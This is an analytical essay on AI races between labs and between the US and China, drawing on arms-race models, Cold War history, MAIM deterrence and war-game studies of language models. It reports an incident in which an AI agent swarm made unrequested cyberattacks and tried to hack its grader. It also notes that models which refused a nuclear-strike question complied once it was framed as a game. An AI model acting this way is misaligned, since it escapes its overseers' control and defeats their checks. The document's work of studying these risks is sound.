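Some evidence suggests that customers reward safety. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, which lose money when a model fails, and it has overtaken OpenAI in revenue. Those customers may value Claude's reliability, or just its coding ability. Other buyers have been forgiving. In July 2025, xAI's Grok praised Hitler in public posts, and within a week the US Defense Department announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million.

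### The race to the top

Amodei has long argued that a careful company at the frontier can make its competitors more careful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls this a "Race to the Top" and describes it as "showing by example that responsible practices are possible", so that competition for staff and customers pushes other companies to adopt them. Amodei denies that the point is to reach powerful AI before less careful developers do.

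Recruitment is Amodei's main example. People often join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice, "almost without fail". Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect. Competitors can also adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes.

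The history of safety frameworks fits this account. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, followed by OpenAI in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Even *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a critique by a pseudonymous LessWrong writer, accepts that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. But governments were also pressing for such policies, so imitation is one explanation among several. Britain asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and 16 companies promised to write frameworks at the Seoul summit in May 2024.

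Weaker practices may spread in the same way. Anthropic's footnote about careless rivals appeared in October 2024, Google DeepMind's reservation in February 2025 and OpenAI's clause in April 2025. The companies may have copied one another or reached the same conclusion separately. By July 2026, reviewers had found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

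Amodei says the strategy works better for the leading company, but admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that by racing toward superintelligence to set an example, Anthropic induces others to race too. Amodei also notes that a company can set an example from second place, though less powerfully, which Mowshowitz thinks weakens the case for trying to lead.

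How much this objection matters depends on how much Anthropic has sped up its competitors, and on whether its better practices would be enough even if everyone adopted them. Nobody has measured either. If competitors would have advanced almost as fast without Anthropic, setting an example has done little harm. If its products and revenue have made them move faster, the better practices may not make up for the lost time. Amodei thinks careful work can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate", and if he is right, spreading them achieves much less.

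Others object to leaving the matter to the company. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes Amodei is sincere but notes that his concern wasn't strong enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing, and that each of his proposals would benefit Anthropic. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026, posting as So8res) that a company which builds a dangerous technology because others would do it worse has a special duty to change the circumstances that make this seem necessary. Amodei could answer that Anthropic is trying to do this by calling for legislation.

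### What outside graders found

The most detailed independent comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), in which a panel of experts grades nine companies. The institute organised a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, so it has a position in this debate. The overall scores for 2026 are taken from eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) and use a scale from 0 to 4.3.

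| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| Current harms | B- | C | C |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- |
| Overall score, July 2026 | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.01 |
| Overall score, July 2025 | 2.64 | 2.10 | 1.76 |

The other six companies all failed on existential safety, which covers preparation for AI that could threaten humanity, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed overall. Since the previous edition, Meta has risen from sixth place to fourth, while xAI has fallen from fourth to seventh. Companies in the same market therefore behave very differently, which suggests that competition alone does not determine how careful they are.

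The companies behind the leaders got the lowest grades. They may have done less safety work in order to catch up, or, being smaller, they may have had fewer people to write the documents that graders read. Mistral came last, but it is not close to the frontier and is based in the European Union, where the rules are strictest, so neither a close race nor a lack of regulation obviously explains its grade.

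All three leaders scored slightly higher in 2026 than in 2025, even though reviewers found they had weakened their promises to pause. The institute changes its criteria between editions, so small differences mean little. It also gives credit for publishing information, so a company that replaces a promise to pause with a promise to publish regular risk reports could improve its score for information sharing while becoming freer to continue development.

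## How well does the Cold War comparison fit AI?

Developers that weaken their safety promises often cite careless rivals as the reason. Governments reason the same way about each other, usually with the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union in mind. Some people conclude from that race that a democracy has to stay ahead of a hostile dictatorship. Others see two states that built tens of thousands of weapons neither wanted to use, partly because each misjudged the other, and then needed decades of diplomacy to get rid of most of them.

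Both lessons assume that the United States and China are reacting to each other as the superpowers did. The physicist Lewis Fry Richardson expressed that assumption mathematically.

### Two equations for an arms race

Let x and y be the arms of countries A and B. Richardson's equations give the rate at which each changes:

**dx/dt = ky − ax + g**

**dy/dt = lx − by + h**

The coefficients k and l measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms. Richardson called a and b "fatigue", because they measure how much the burden of a country's existing arms discourages it from adding more. The constants g and h stand for grievance, which makes a country arm even if its rival has no arms.

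Suppose two identical countries each spend $50 billion a year on arms, and grievance alone would raise each budget by $10 billion a year. In the first case below, k and l are 0.1 while a and b are 0.2. Each country's budget then rises by $10 billion a year for every $100 billion its rival spends, and falls by $20 billion a year for every $100 billion it spends itself. In the second case, k and l are 0.2 while a and b are 0.1.

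| Year | Fatigue stronger than reaction ($bn) | Reaction stronger than fatigue ($bn) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 5 | 70 | 147 |
| 10 | 82 | 308 |
| 20 | 93 | 1,008 |

The first race settles at $100 billion each, where reaction and grievance together balance fatigue, but the second never settles. With grievances on both sides, a race levels off only if ab is greater than kl. If A permanently adds $1 of arms, B's resting level rises by l/b dollars, and A's then rises by k/a times that amount. In the first race, each response is half as large as the one before, so the responses die out. In the second, each is twice as large, so they keep growing. One country can overreact without causing a runaway race if the other underreacts enough.

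Richardson compared his arms race model with the military spending of the two European alliances from 1908 to 1914, which grew roughly exponentially. But Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, points out that exponential growth could also come from pressures inside each country, such as an arms industry with political influence, or from fear of some third country. Later tests found only limited support for stable equations of this kind. India and Pakistan fitted better than most from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern seems to have broken down around the time both became nuclear powers.

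AI spending is rising in both countries, but that doesn't prove an arms race either, because American developers may be reacting mostly to one another and to their customers. Richardson didn't think arms races were inevitable, and described his equations as "what people would do if they did not stop to think".

### When one state's defence threatens another

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, argues that a state that only wants to be left alone may still react to its neighbour's arms, because one state's defences make others less safe. Before 1914 Britain depended on imports and needed a navy to protect its shipping. Whatever Britain intended, the same navy could seize Germany's colonies and cut off its trade. The British thought only Germany's fleet was a threat, since no naval victory could bring them closer to Berlin, and they overlooked the colonies and trade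 that Germany could lose.

The dilemma is milder when defence is easier than attack. Suppose $50 of defence offsets $100 of offensive arms. If A spends $100, B restores its safety with $50, A answers with $25, and the race ends after the two have spent about $200 in total. If offsetting $100 takes $200 instead, the responses grow to $200, $400 and $800. When attack is easier, each side also has a reason to strike first. In 1914 the great powers believed that attack had the advantage, and Jervis argues that this belief helped start a war in which trenches and machine guns in fact favoured defence.

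It also matters whether countries can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. A country can build fortifications without frightening its neighbours, because fortifications can't be used to invade. AI models aren't reassuring in this way, because the same model can be used for defence and attack. According to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, access to the company's Mythos Preview model let Firefox fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. An intelligence agency with the same model could have used such bugs to break into computers.

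Whether AI favours attack or defence in computer security probably depends on timing. Once the maker of a program fixes a flaw and users install the fix, attackers can no longer exploit it. But whoever gets a new model first has weeks or months when most targets are still unprotected. If each model finds flaws that the last one missed, faster progress means more of these periods, and a short lead becomes more frightening to the side that is behind.

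Jervis adds that a state that could survive being cheated can safely wait to see what its rival does. Before the United States built the hydrogen bomb, its officials disagreed about whether it was in that position. Opponents of a crash programme thought the country would be safe even if the Soviet Union got ahead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe almost certain. The current dispute over how much a few months' lead in AI matters is very similar.

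### The bomb, the missile gap and the treaties

The United States began its atomic bomb project because it feared a German one. In November 1944, the American intelligence mission Alsos captured papers in Strasbourg that convinced its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, that Germany was not close to building a bomb. The American project continued at full speed. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos that December, and appears to have been the only scientist to resign on moral grounds. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the United States tested its first bomb in July and bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August.

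Rotblat later recalled that many colleagues had stayed on the Manhattan Project to find out whether the bomb would work, while some hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan and others feared for their careers. A project can therefore continue after the rival that justified it has dropped out. Momentum is only part of the explanation, because the war with Japan was a real reason to continue and few people on the project had seen the intelligence about Germany. American AI developers would also have other reasons to continue if Chinese developers dropped out, since they would still be competing with one another.

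The "missile gap" is a clearer case of exaggerating a rival's strength. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, many Americans believed it was far ahead in long-range missiles. In August 1958 American intelligence agencies judged that it could have 500 such missiles in 1961, or in 1962 at the latest. John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in the 1960 presidential campaign. In September 1961, with photographs from the new Corona satellites, the agencies cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. The true figure was about four, and the United States was ahead.

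The error had helped Nikita Khrushchev, who boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, the US Air Force, which wanted more missiles, and Kennedy, who was running for president. Kennedy's government still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union then expanded its own force and had more intercontinental missiles than the United States by about 1970, though it had reasons besides the American buildup, including its retreat in the Cuban missile crisis.

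American intelligence also underestimated the Soviet Union. In September 1949, three weeks after the first Soviet atomic bomb test, the CIA still thought the most likely date for a first Soviet bomb was mid-1953. Without direct evidence, governments guess badly about a rival's strength, and their guesses can be too low as well as too high.

Satellites later made treaties possible. In the SALT agreements of 1972, the two governments froze the number of missile launchers each had and promised not to interfere with each other's satellites. They also limited defences against missiles, because a country that could shield itself might feel free to attack. But satellite images showed only the silos and not the warheads inside each missile, and the agreements did not limit warheads. Both sides put several warheads on each missile, so their arsenals kept growing.

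Deeper cuts required on-site inspections. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 shorter- and medium-range missiles, and in 1991 they agreed to limit warheads as well as launchers. The world's nuclear stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to roughly 12,000. New START, the last of these treaties, expired in February 2026, three years after Russia suspended its participation.

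AI agreements would probably run into the same difficulty as SALT. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they can't show whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions. If two governments limited the computing power used for training because it was easiest to check, developers might work harder on algorithms, just as the superpowers put more warheads on each missile. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that the United States use its AI talks with China to prepare ways of verifying an agreement. That seems sensible even if no agreement is close, since the first Corona satellite photographs came almost twelve years before SALT.

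### Are the United States and China racing?

American officials talk as if they were in a contest with China. On 20 November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called a continued American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers use in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The military is also involved. CFR's *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* cites a report that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency to work on offensive cyber operations, presumably against China and Iran.

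China has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips, by Anthropic's account, and its army buys commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate groups of unmanned vehicles. China also competes for influence abroad. Asia Times (2026) reports that in July it announced AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South.

All this shows rivalry, but an arms race requires each side to build because the other does, and the evidence for that is mixed. China's effort to make its own chips does not seem to have begun as a reaction to American export controls. Anthropic notes that two of the effort's main programmes, Made in China 2025 and a national chip fund, began years before the controls. Much of Chinese policy also has goals other than being first to build the most powerful model. Beijing's AI+ initiative, for example, gives priority to using AI across the economy.

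Chip sales are even harder to reconcile with an arms race. The United States allows Nvidia to sell China the H200, its second-tier AI chip, under licence. A government determined to reach AGI first would presumably buy as many as it could get, but Bessent says China has ordered few because it is trying to build up its own suppliers. Chinese companies may want the chips more than their government does. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article in an industry newsletter, estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. At about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, that would be a million chips.

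The United States and China are also talking. At a summit in May 2026 they agreed to begin an official dialogue on AI, the first under Trump (Washington Examiner, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, 2026). In September they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). Earlier talks, in Geneva in May 2024, went badly. The United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials, a mismatch that Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* warns against repeating.

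When Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent. The Chinese account is vaguer. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), a report from the state news agency Xinhua, says Xi called for joint work against AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control, but does not mention a military agreement.

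Such statements are hard to interpret because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so "security risks" could refer to AI that escapes control, to cyberattacks or to political unrest. Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre at a leading Beijing university, warns more specifically that in a climate of deep mistrust, either power could mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation, and that AI could help small groups make biological weapons. Official media voice complaints as well as concern. People's Daily Online's *AI for good major countries should shoulder their responsibility* (2026) quotes experts who call AI a shared asset of humanity, and accuses American institutions and companies of smearing China's AI industry.

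These statements are some evidence that Beijing sees a common danger, and they make talks easier, but China gives up nothing by making them. Limiting its own developers or letting outsiders inspect a data centre would be much stronger evidence. The United States hasn't offered to do either.

### What chip controls do to a rival

The American government tries to hold China back mainly through export controls. In November 2026 the Commerce Department's export-control bureau (BIS, 2026) issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from getting around the controls by renting chips abroad. Data centres now need a licence to use advanced chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. Exporters also need one to ship such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the buyer is American, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule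 Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. The rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

In Richardson's model, a control of this kind raises b, the drag on China's build-up. In the earlier example, where each country's spending settled at 100, raising b from 0.2 to 0.3 lowers spending to 80 for the United States and 60 for China. But controls may also add to China's grievance, h. If h also doubles from 10 to 20, both countries return to 100. These numbers are invented, but the dispute over controls is about whether the added grievance offsets the added drag.

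Anthropic thinks the drag is by far the larger effect. It cites an analysis of company plans in which the total computing power of Huawei's AI chips equals 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027, and notes that executives at leading Chinese developers complain about the shortage. Tao (2026), in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, reports that Chinese analysts accept that tighter controls could limit access to computing power but expect them to speed up the move to domestic chips. Both views could be right at different times, since controls might slow Chinese developers for several years and leave the United States with less influence over them afterwards.

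### Does a democratic lead make the world safer?

Anthropic's case for an American lead starts with what AI could do for a dictatorship. Authoritarian governments have always needed large numbers of people to watch and punish everyone else, and some of those people may refuse. AI could do that work instead. A lead in AI could also bring a military advantage quickly, since an army can start using a new model within weeks.

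The rest of the case is about safety. If Chinese developers are close behind, companies in both countries will feel pressure to skip precautions, and governments will hesitate to regulate. Anthropic believes tighter controls and less copying could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, which would also help the United States negotiate. Dario Amodei has argued that developers in democracies can slow down by up to the length of their lead, so a longer lead would allow more time for safety work.

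This is a serious argument, but the lead helps safety only if someone uses it to slow down. A two-year lead over China would not give OpenAI any lead over Anthropic, so American companies would still need a way to slow down together. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, accepts this and calls for coordination among democratic developers as well as talks with authoritarian governments. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, because the same measures would hurt Chinese companies that undercut its prices.

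Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop, but thinks the argument leaves out several steps. A better model isn't enough to produce drones, which also require factories, minerals, engineers and energy. The country with the best model might not have the best robots or the most useful AI in its hospitals. Bauschard also thinks Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI might escape human control but treating it as an obedient weapon when he discusses China.

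History gives Bauschard some support. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years, a longer lead than Anthropic hopes for. In that time it failed to prevent a communist takeover in Czechoslovakia or the Soviet blockade of West Berlin. It had few bombs and little wish to use them, and an AI lead might be easier to turn into power, but a technical lead does not automatically bring domination.

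Bauschard's larger worry is that the race could cause the conflict it is supposed to prevent. A lead that American officials consider a safe margin could convince Chinese leaders that they are running out of time to act, and they might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects. The missile gap shows how talk of a race can become self-fulfilling, since belief in a largely imaginary Soviet lead helped to produce a real American build-up. But talk alone didn't create the present rivalry. China's chip programmes are real, and even if the American government stopped using the word "race", it would still have to decide whether to sell China the best chips.

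### Where the comparison breaks down

Private companies own the leading AI models and compete with both domestic and foreign rivals, whereas governments owned the Cold War's nuclear warheads and could sign treaties about them. The American government has some control over AI companies. In June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, as CFR reports. But the government doesn't direct the company's research, so a treaty would also need domestic laws to bind developers, unless the government first merged them into a single national project.

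Unlike missiles, AI has civilian uses and earns revenue that funds much of its growth. The expense of weapons, which Richardson called fatigue, might level off an ordinary arms race, but this restraint is weaker for AI. Much of AI's growth would also happen without any foreign rival. A limit on AI would deprive people of useful products, possibly including medicines, while a limit on warheads deprived civilians of almost nothing.

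Soviet spies obtained the design of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb closely followed it, but the Soviet Union still had to produce the plutonium. An AI developer can learn from a rival's model just by asking it millions of questions. In April 2026 the White House accused China of doing this on an industrial scale (Fox Business' *White House accuses China of 'industrial-scale' AI technology theft*). Copying shortens any lead. It also gives the leader a reason to keep its best models private, which leaves rivals knowing less about what they face.

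**Unclear finish lines.** A nuclear test proves that a country has the bomb, but there is no agreed test for AGI. One government might believe its rival had reached AGI while the rival thought it was still years away. In one paper, Anthropic warns that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line, but also calls the contest largely "a race for compute".

A nuclear warhead can go off by accident, but an AI system might also choose its own targets. Amodei describes an incident in 2026 in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for and tried to hack the system grading them. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet. If that is even roughly right, a state that built such a system would endanger itself as well as its rival, so it would have a reason to hold back even if it distrusted the other side completely. The superpowers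 never had as strong a reason to fear their own weapons. As with companies, though, that fear won't restrain a state that expects its rival to go ahead anyway.

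## How could an AI race lead to conflict by accident?

A government that fears a rival's AI might go to war on purpose or without meaning to. Military planners distinguish three ways a conflict can escalate. In deliberate escalation, a government knowingly crosses a line to gain an advantage or avoid defeat. In inadvertent escalation, it acts on purpose but doesn't realise that the other side will think it has crossed a line. In accidental escalation, somebody makes a mistake, such as bombing the wrong target.

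Escalation would be accidental if an AI agent broke into a foreign power grid without orders. It would be inadvertent if an attacker hacked a rival's data centre as routine spying and the victim treated it as an act of war. A missile strike on the same data centre would be deliberate escalation. Training and testing help to prevent accidents, and governments can make inadvertent escalation less likely by telling each other which actions they consider unacceptable.

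An accident can also lead to a deliberate attack based on a false belief. *False Alarms, True Dangers?* (Barrett, 2016) describes how a nuclear conflict could begin if a country mistook a military exercise, the weather or a malfunction for an attack.

### Two scares in 1983 and a crash in 2010

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had fired five missiles, which would have taken about half an hour to arrive. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had orders to pass the warning to his superiors, according to RFE/RL. Tensions were already high because Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner on 1 September, killing 269 people.

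Petrov judged the alarm false. As Physics Today recounts, he thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and he doubted the satellite technology. Ground radar, which would have picked up real missiles minutes later, showed nothing unusual. The satellite had detected sunlight reflected off clouds, according to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation.

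That November, NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. The Soviet 4th Air Army went on alert and prepared for the immediate use of nuclear weapons, according to records described by the National Security Archive, a Washington research institute. Leonard Perroots, an American air force intelligence officer, decided not to escalate. In a 1990 report that stayed secret until 2015, a presidential advisory board concluded that the United States might have put its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger".

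Historians disagree about how close the exercise came to causing a war. *The War Scare That Wasn't* (Miles, 2020) finds that the Soviet project for detecting a surprise attack was far from operational and that Warsaw Pact observers watched the exercise calmly. The Petrov incident is the safer example because nobody disputes that the alarm was false.

The stock-market crash of 6 May 2010 happened much faster. According to American regulators, a fund company used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on a share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed trading programs bought some of the contracts and resold them to one another, trading more than 27,000 in 14 seconds but adding only about 200 to their holdings. This raised the trading volume, so the first program sold faster, even though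 few new buyers had appeared.

The Dow Jones index fell almost 1,000 points before recovering most of the loss, and some shares briefly traded for a cent. An automatic five-second pause in futures trading helped stop the fall. American prosecutors later accused a London trader of contributing to the crash with fake orders, so the selling program was probably not the only cause.

Petrov had minutes to decide, while traders in 2010 had seconds. Both cases involved a misleading signal, and Able Archer may have too. But in 1983 people decided how to respond to the warnings, and Petrov and Perroots both chose to do less than they could have. In 2010 programs reacted to one another, and people had time to think only once trading paused.

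### How AI rivalry could recreate these conditions

A state might attack because it fears a rival is about to gain a decisive lead. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives two nuclear precedents. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme. AI could revive such fears if it could find the submarines or mobile missile launchers that nuclear powers rely on to retaliate. Even an imaginary lead could cause alarm, as the missile gap did. But the United States did not attack China's programme, so fear of a rising rival doesn't always lead to war.

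Militaries may also deploy AI before they understand how it behaves in a crisis. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) reports that American national security agencies already use commercial language models. *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026) warns that current systems could speed up escalation and overwhelm leaders with information. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), all the nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea have said in some form that humans will control the use of nuclear weapons. Those statements still allow AI to shape what those humans see and which options they consider.

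A government might even want less human control, because an enemy may doubt that a leader would carry out a nuclear threat, and an automatic response gives the leader less chance to back down. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. If they are right, a state could gain bargaining power by removing the person who might recognise a false alarm.

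AI agents could also start a conflict between themselves. If agents like the OpenAI swarm that Amodei described attacked a foreign target, the victim would see the damage but couldn't tell that nobody had ordered it. If the victim's own agents retaliated automatically, the conflict could be well under way before any official knew. The closest precedent is the 2010 crash, but an attack on a power grid can't be cancelled afterwards, as stock exchanges did with more than 20,000 of that day's trades.

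### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to use the fear of a rival's lead to keep the peace. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI when they published it.

Their argument starts with a state that sees its rival building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If the rival loses control of the system, everyone is in danger. If the rival keeps control, it could dominate everyone else. The state therefore has a reason to disable the project in either case, and it can choose from increasingly serious measures:

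1. spying on the developer's staff, devices and buildings
2. covert sabotage, such as corrupting training data or making chips fail more often
3. open cyberattacks on a data centre's power or cooling
4. physical attacks on data centres
5. threats or attacks against targets unrelated to AI

The rival would struggle to protect its data centres. Those above ground can't withstand hypersonic missiles, and underground ones could take three to five times as long to build. A government that expects sabotage would therefore see little point in trying to monopolise superintelligence.

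Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this stand-off arises by default but that governments must maintain it. They say governments should make clear in advance what they would attack and how, improve their cyberweapons so that they don't need missiles, and build data centres far from cities. Governments should also agree not to fortify the data centres, as the superpowers agreed to limit missile defences in 1972. The threat of sabotage would give each side leverage to demand inspections, which could show whether a data centre houses a dangerous project or only serves customers. They intend the stand-off to buy time for verified agreements, not to last for decades.

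### Can a state tell when to strike?

The proposal works only if each state can see what the other is doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this is harder than the proposal's supporters acknowledge. Suppose a country has 50 large data centres, one of which is secretly being used to build a dangerous system. A spy agency that detects 90 percent of such projects and wrongly suspects 10 percent of ordinary data centres would raise about five false alarms and still have a 10 percent chance of missing the real project. These numbers are invented, but false alarms will outnumber correct ones whenever dangerous projects are rare and intelligence is imperfect.

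The states also need to know when to act. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* stresses that there must be some level of progress that outsiders can detect and stop in time. A missile launch is a clear event, but AI improves gradually. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang worry most about fully automated AI research, which could produce a sudden leap. Yet developers are already automating their research a little more with each new model. A government that waited for full automation might act too late, but if it acted earlier, it would be attacking a company for its normal business.

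Sabotage could cause misunderstandings. *Superintelligence Strategy* points out that training runs often fail for ordinary reasons, so sabotage can pass for an ordinary fault. A developer might also make the opposite mistake and blame a rival for a fault that nobody caused. *Against racing to AGI* adds that if better security made covert sabotage and cyberattacks impossible, deterrence would depend on missile strikes alone and become dangerously unstable.

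*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (Wildeford) rejects the idea of deterrence through mutual sabotage. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies to critics that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its lead in AI into lasting dominance. It argues that states would threaten sabotage anyway, so it is better to combine the threat with stabilising measures. This is a good argument for clear warnings and inspections, which would help even if deterrence were unreliable, but it doesn't show that deterrence would work.

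The historical record shows that states sabotage dangerous projects, not that two equally powerful states can deter each other by threatening to. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear research, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. But Germany was already at war with the Allies, Iran and North Korea were far weaker than their attackers, and North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway.

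### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have tested how language models behave when they make the decisions in a crisis. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), an early study, tested five models, with ten runs in each of three scenarios. In each run, eight copies of one model governed fictional countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack.

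Even with no conflict at the start, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from 10 to 26, on a scale where a single nuclear attack counts for 60. Nuclear attacks made up about 0.2 percent of the actions of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 in that scenario, and 7 percent for a version of GPT-4 without safety training. The ordinary GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. Some runs escalated suddenly, with no pattern the researchers could predict, though all of these models are now obsolete.

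Elbaum and Panter repeated the scenario without an initial conflict, using Mistral 7B, a small model with little safety training. Instructing it to think about de-escalation before acting cut its average escalation score by 57 percent, and making its output less random cut the score by up to 48 percent. They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, but results from one small model are weak evidence for that. A government in a tense race might also instruct its AI to win rather than to de-escalate.

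In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 longer games in which newer models led rival nuclear powers. Each turn, both leaders announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The table shows the percentage of each model's games in which it reached each level or went further.

| | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear attack | Reached all-out nuclear war |
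|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86 | 64 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79 | 29 | 7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64 | 36 | 14 |

Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars were partly accidental. A rule of the game occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more extreme one, and the opponent couldn't tell when it had. But GPT-5.2 had already chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other, so a single replacement was enough to escalate each game to all-out war.

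GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. But Payne set deadlines only in certain scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference. A country that expects its rival to win an AI race would face a similar deadline.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, found less escalation than Payne did. Their AI players led two nuclear powers in a border dispute and avoided war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons only when the designers told the side with the new weapons to settle the dispute on its own terms. The designers ran each version only a few times. The players also described their own moves instead of choosing from a menu as in Payne's games, so it isn't clear which difference between the studies explains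 the calmer result.

In the largest study, Jensen and colleagues asked eight models single questions instead of running whole games. They used 151 scenarios, about half of them on escalation, and collected about 380,000 answers. The models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 percent of escalation answers, but actual use in under 2 percent. When the researchers asked a model the same escalation question five times, it gave the same answer every time for only 43 percent of questions. For 24 percent, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

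These low rates of nuclear use conflict less with Payne's high ones than they seem to. A 2 percent chance per decision gives about a 28 percent chance of at least one nuclear use over 16 independent decisions, roughly the average length of Payne's games. Part of the remaining gap may come from facing an opponent over many turns, which single questions don't involve.

The language and framing of a question can also change a model's answer. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models the same final decision in different languages. According to Jensen and colleagues, some recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. Several models also refused to answer a direct question about launching a strike, but all nine complied when the researchers presented it as a move in an academic game. A refusal in testing is therefore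 a weak safeguard. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says no method yet exists to verify that an advanced model won't cause a catastrophic escalation.

### Which links have evidence?

The best-supported steps from an AI race to accidental conflict are those that have already occurred outside AI. Warning systems have raised false alarms, and trading programs reacting to one another have caused a crash. States have also attacked weapons programmes they feared, as Israel did when it bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The ideas that one nuclear power would attack another over a lead in AI and that threats of sabotage would prevent the race both rest on analogy.

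History also gives some grounds for optimism. CNAS (2024) notes that truly inadvertent wars are rare and that few conflicts have begun without leaders' approval. But leaders have usually had time to stop, and AI could reduce that time. The evidence that it would do so in a real crisis is still weak, because the simulations tested models without officials who could question or overrule them. A more useful experiment would present experienced officers with a false alarm, give AI advice to only some of them, and compare how long each group waited before recommending a response.

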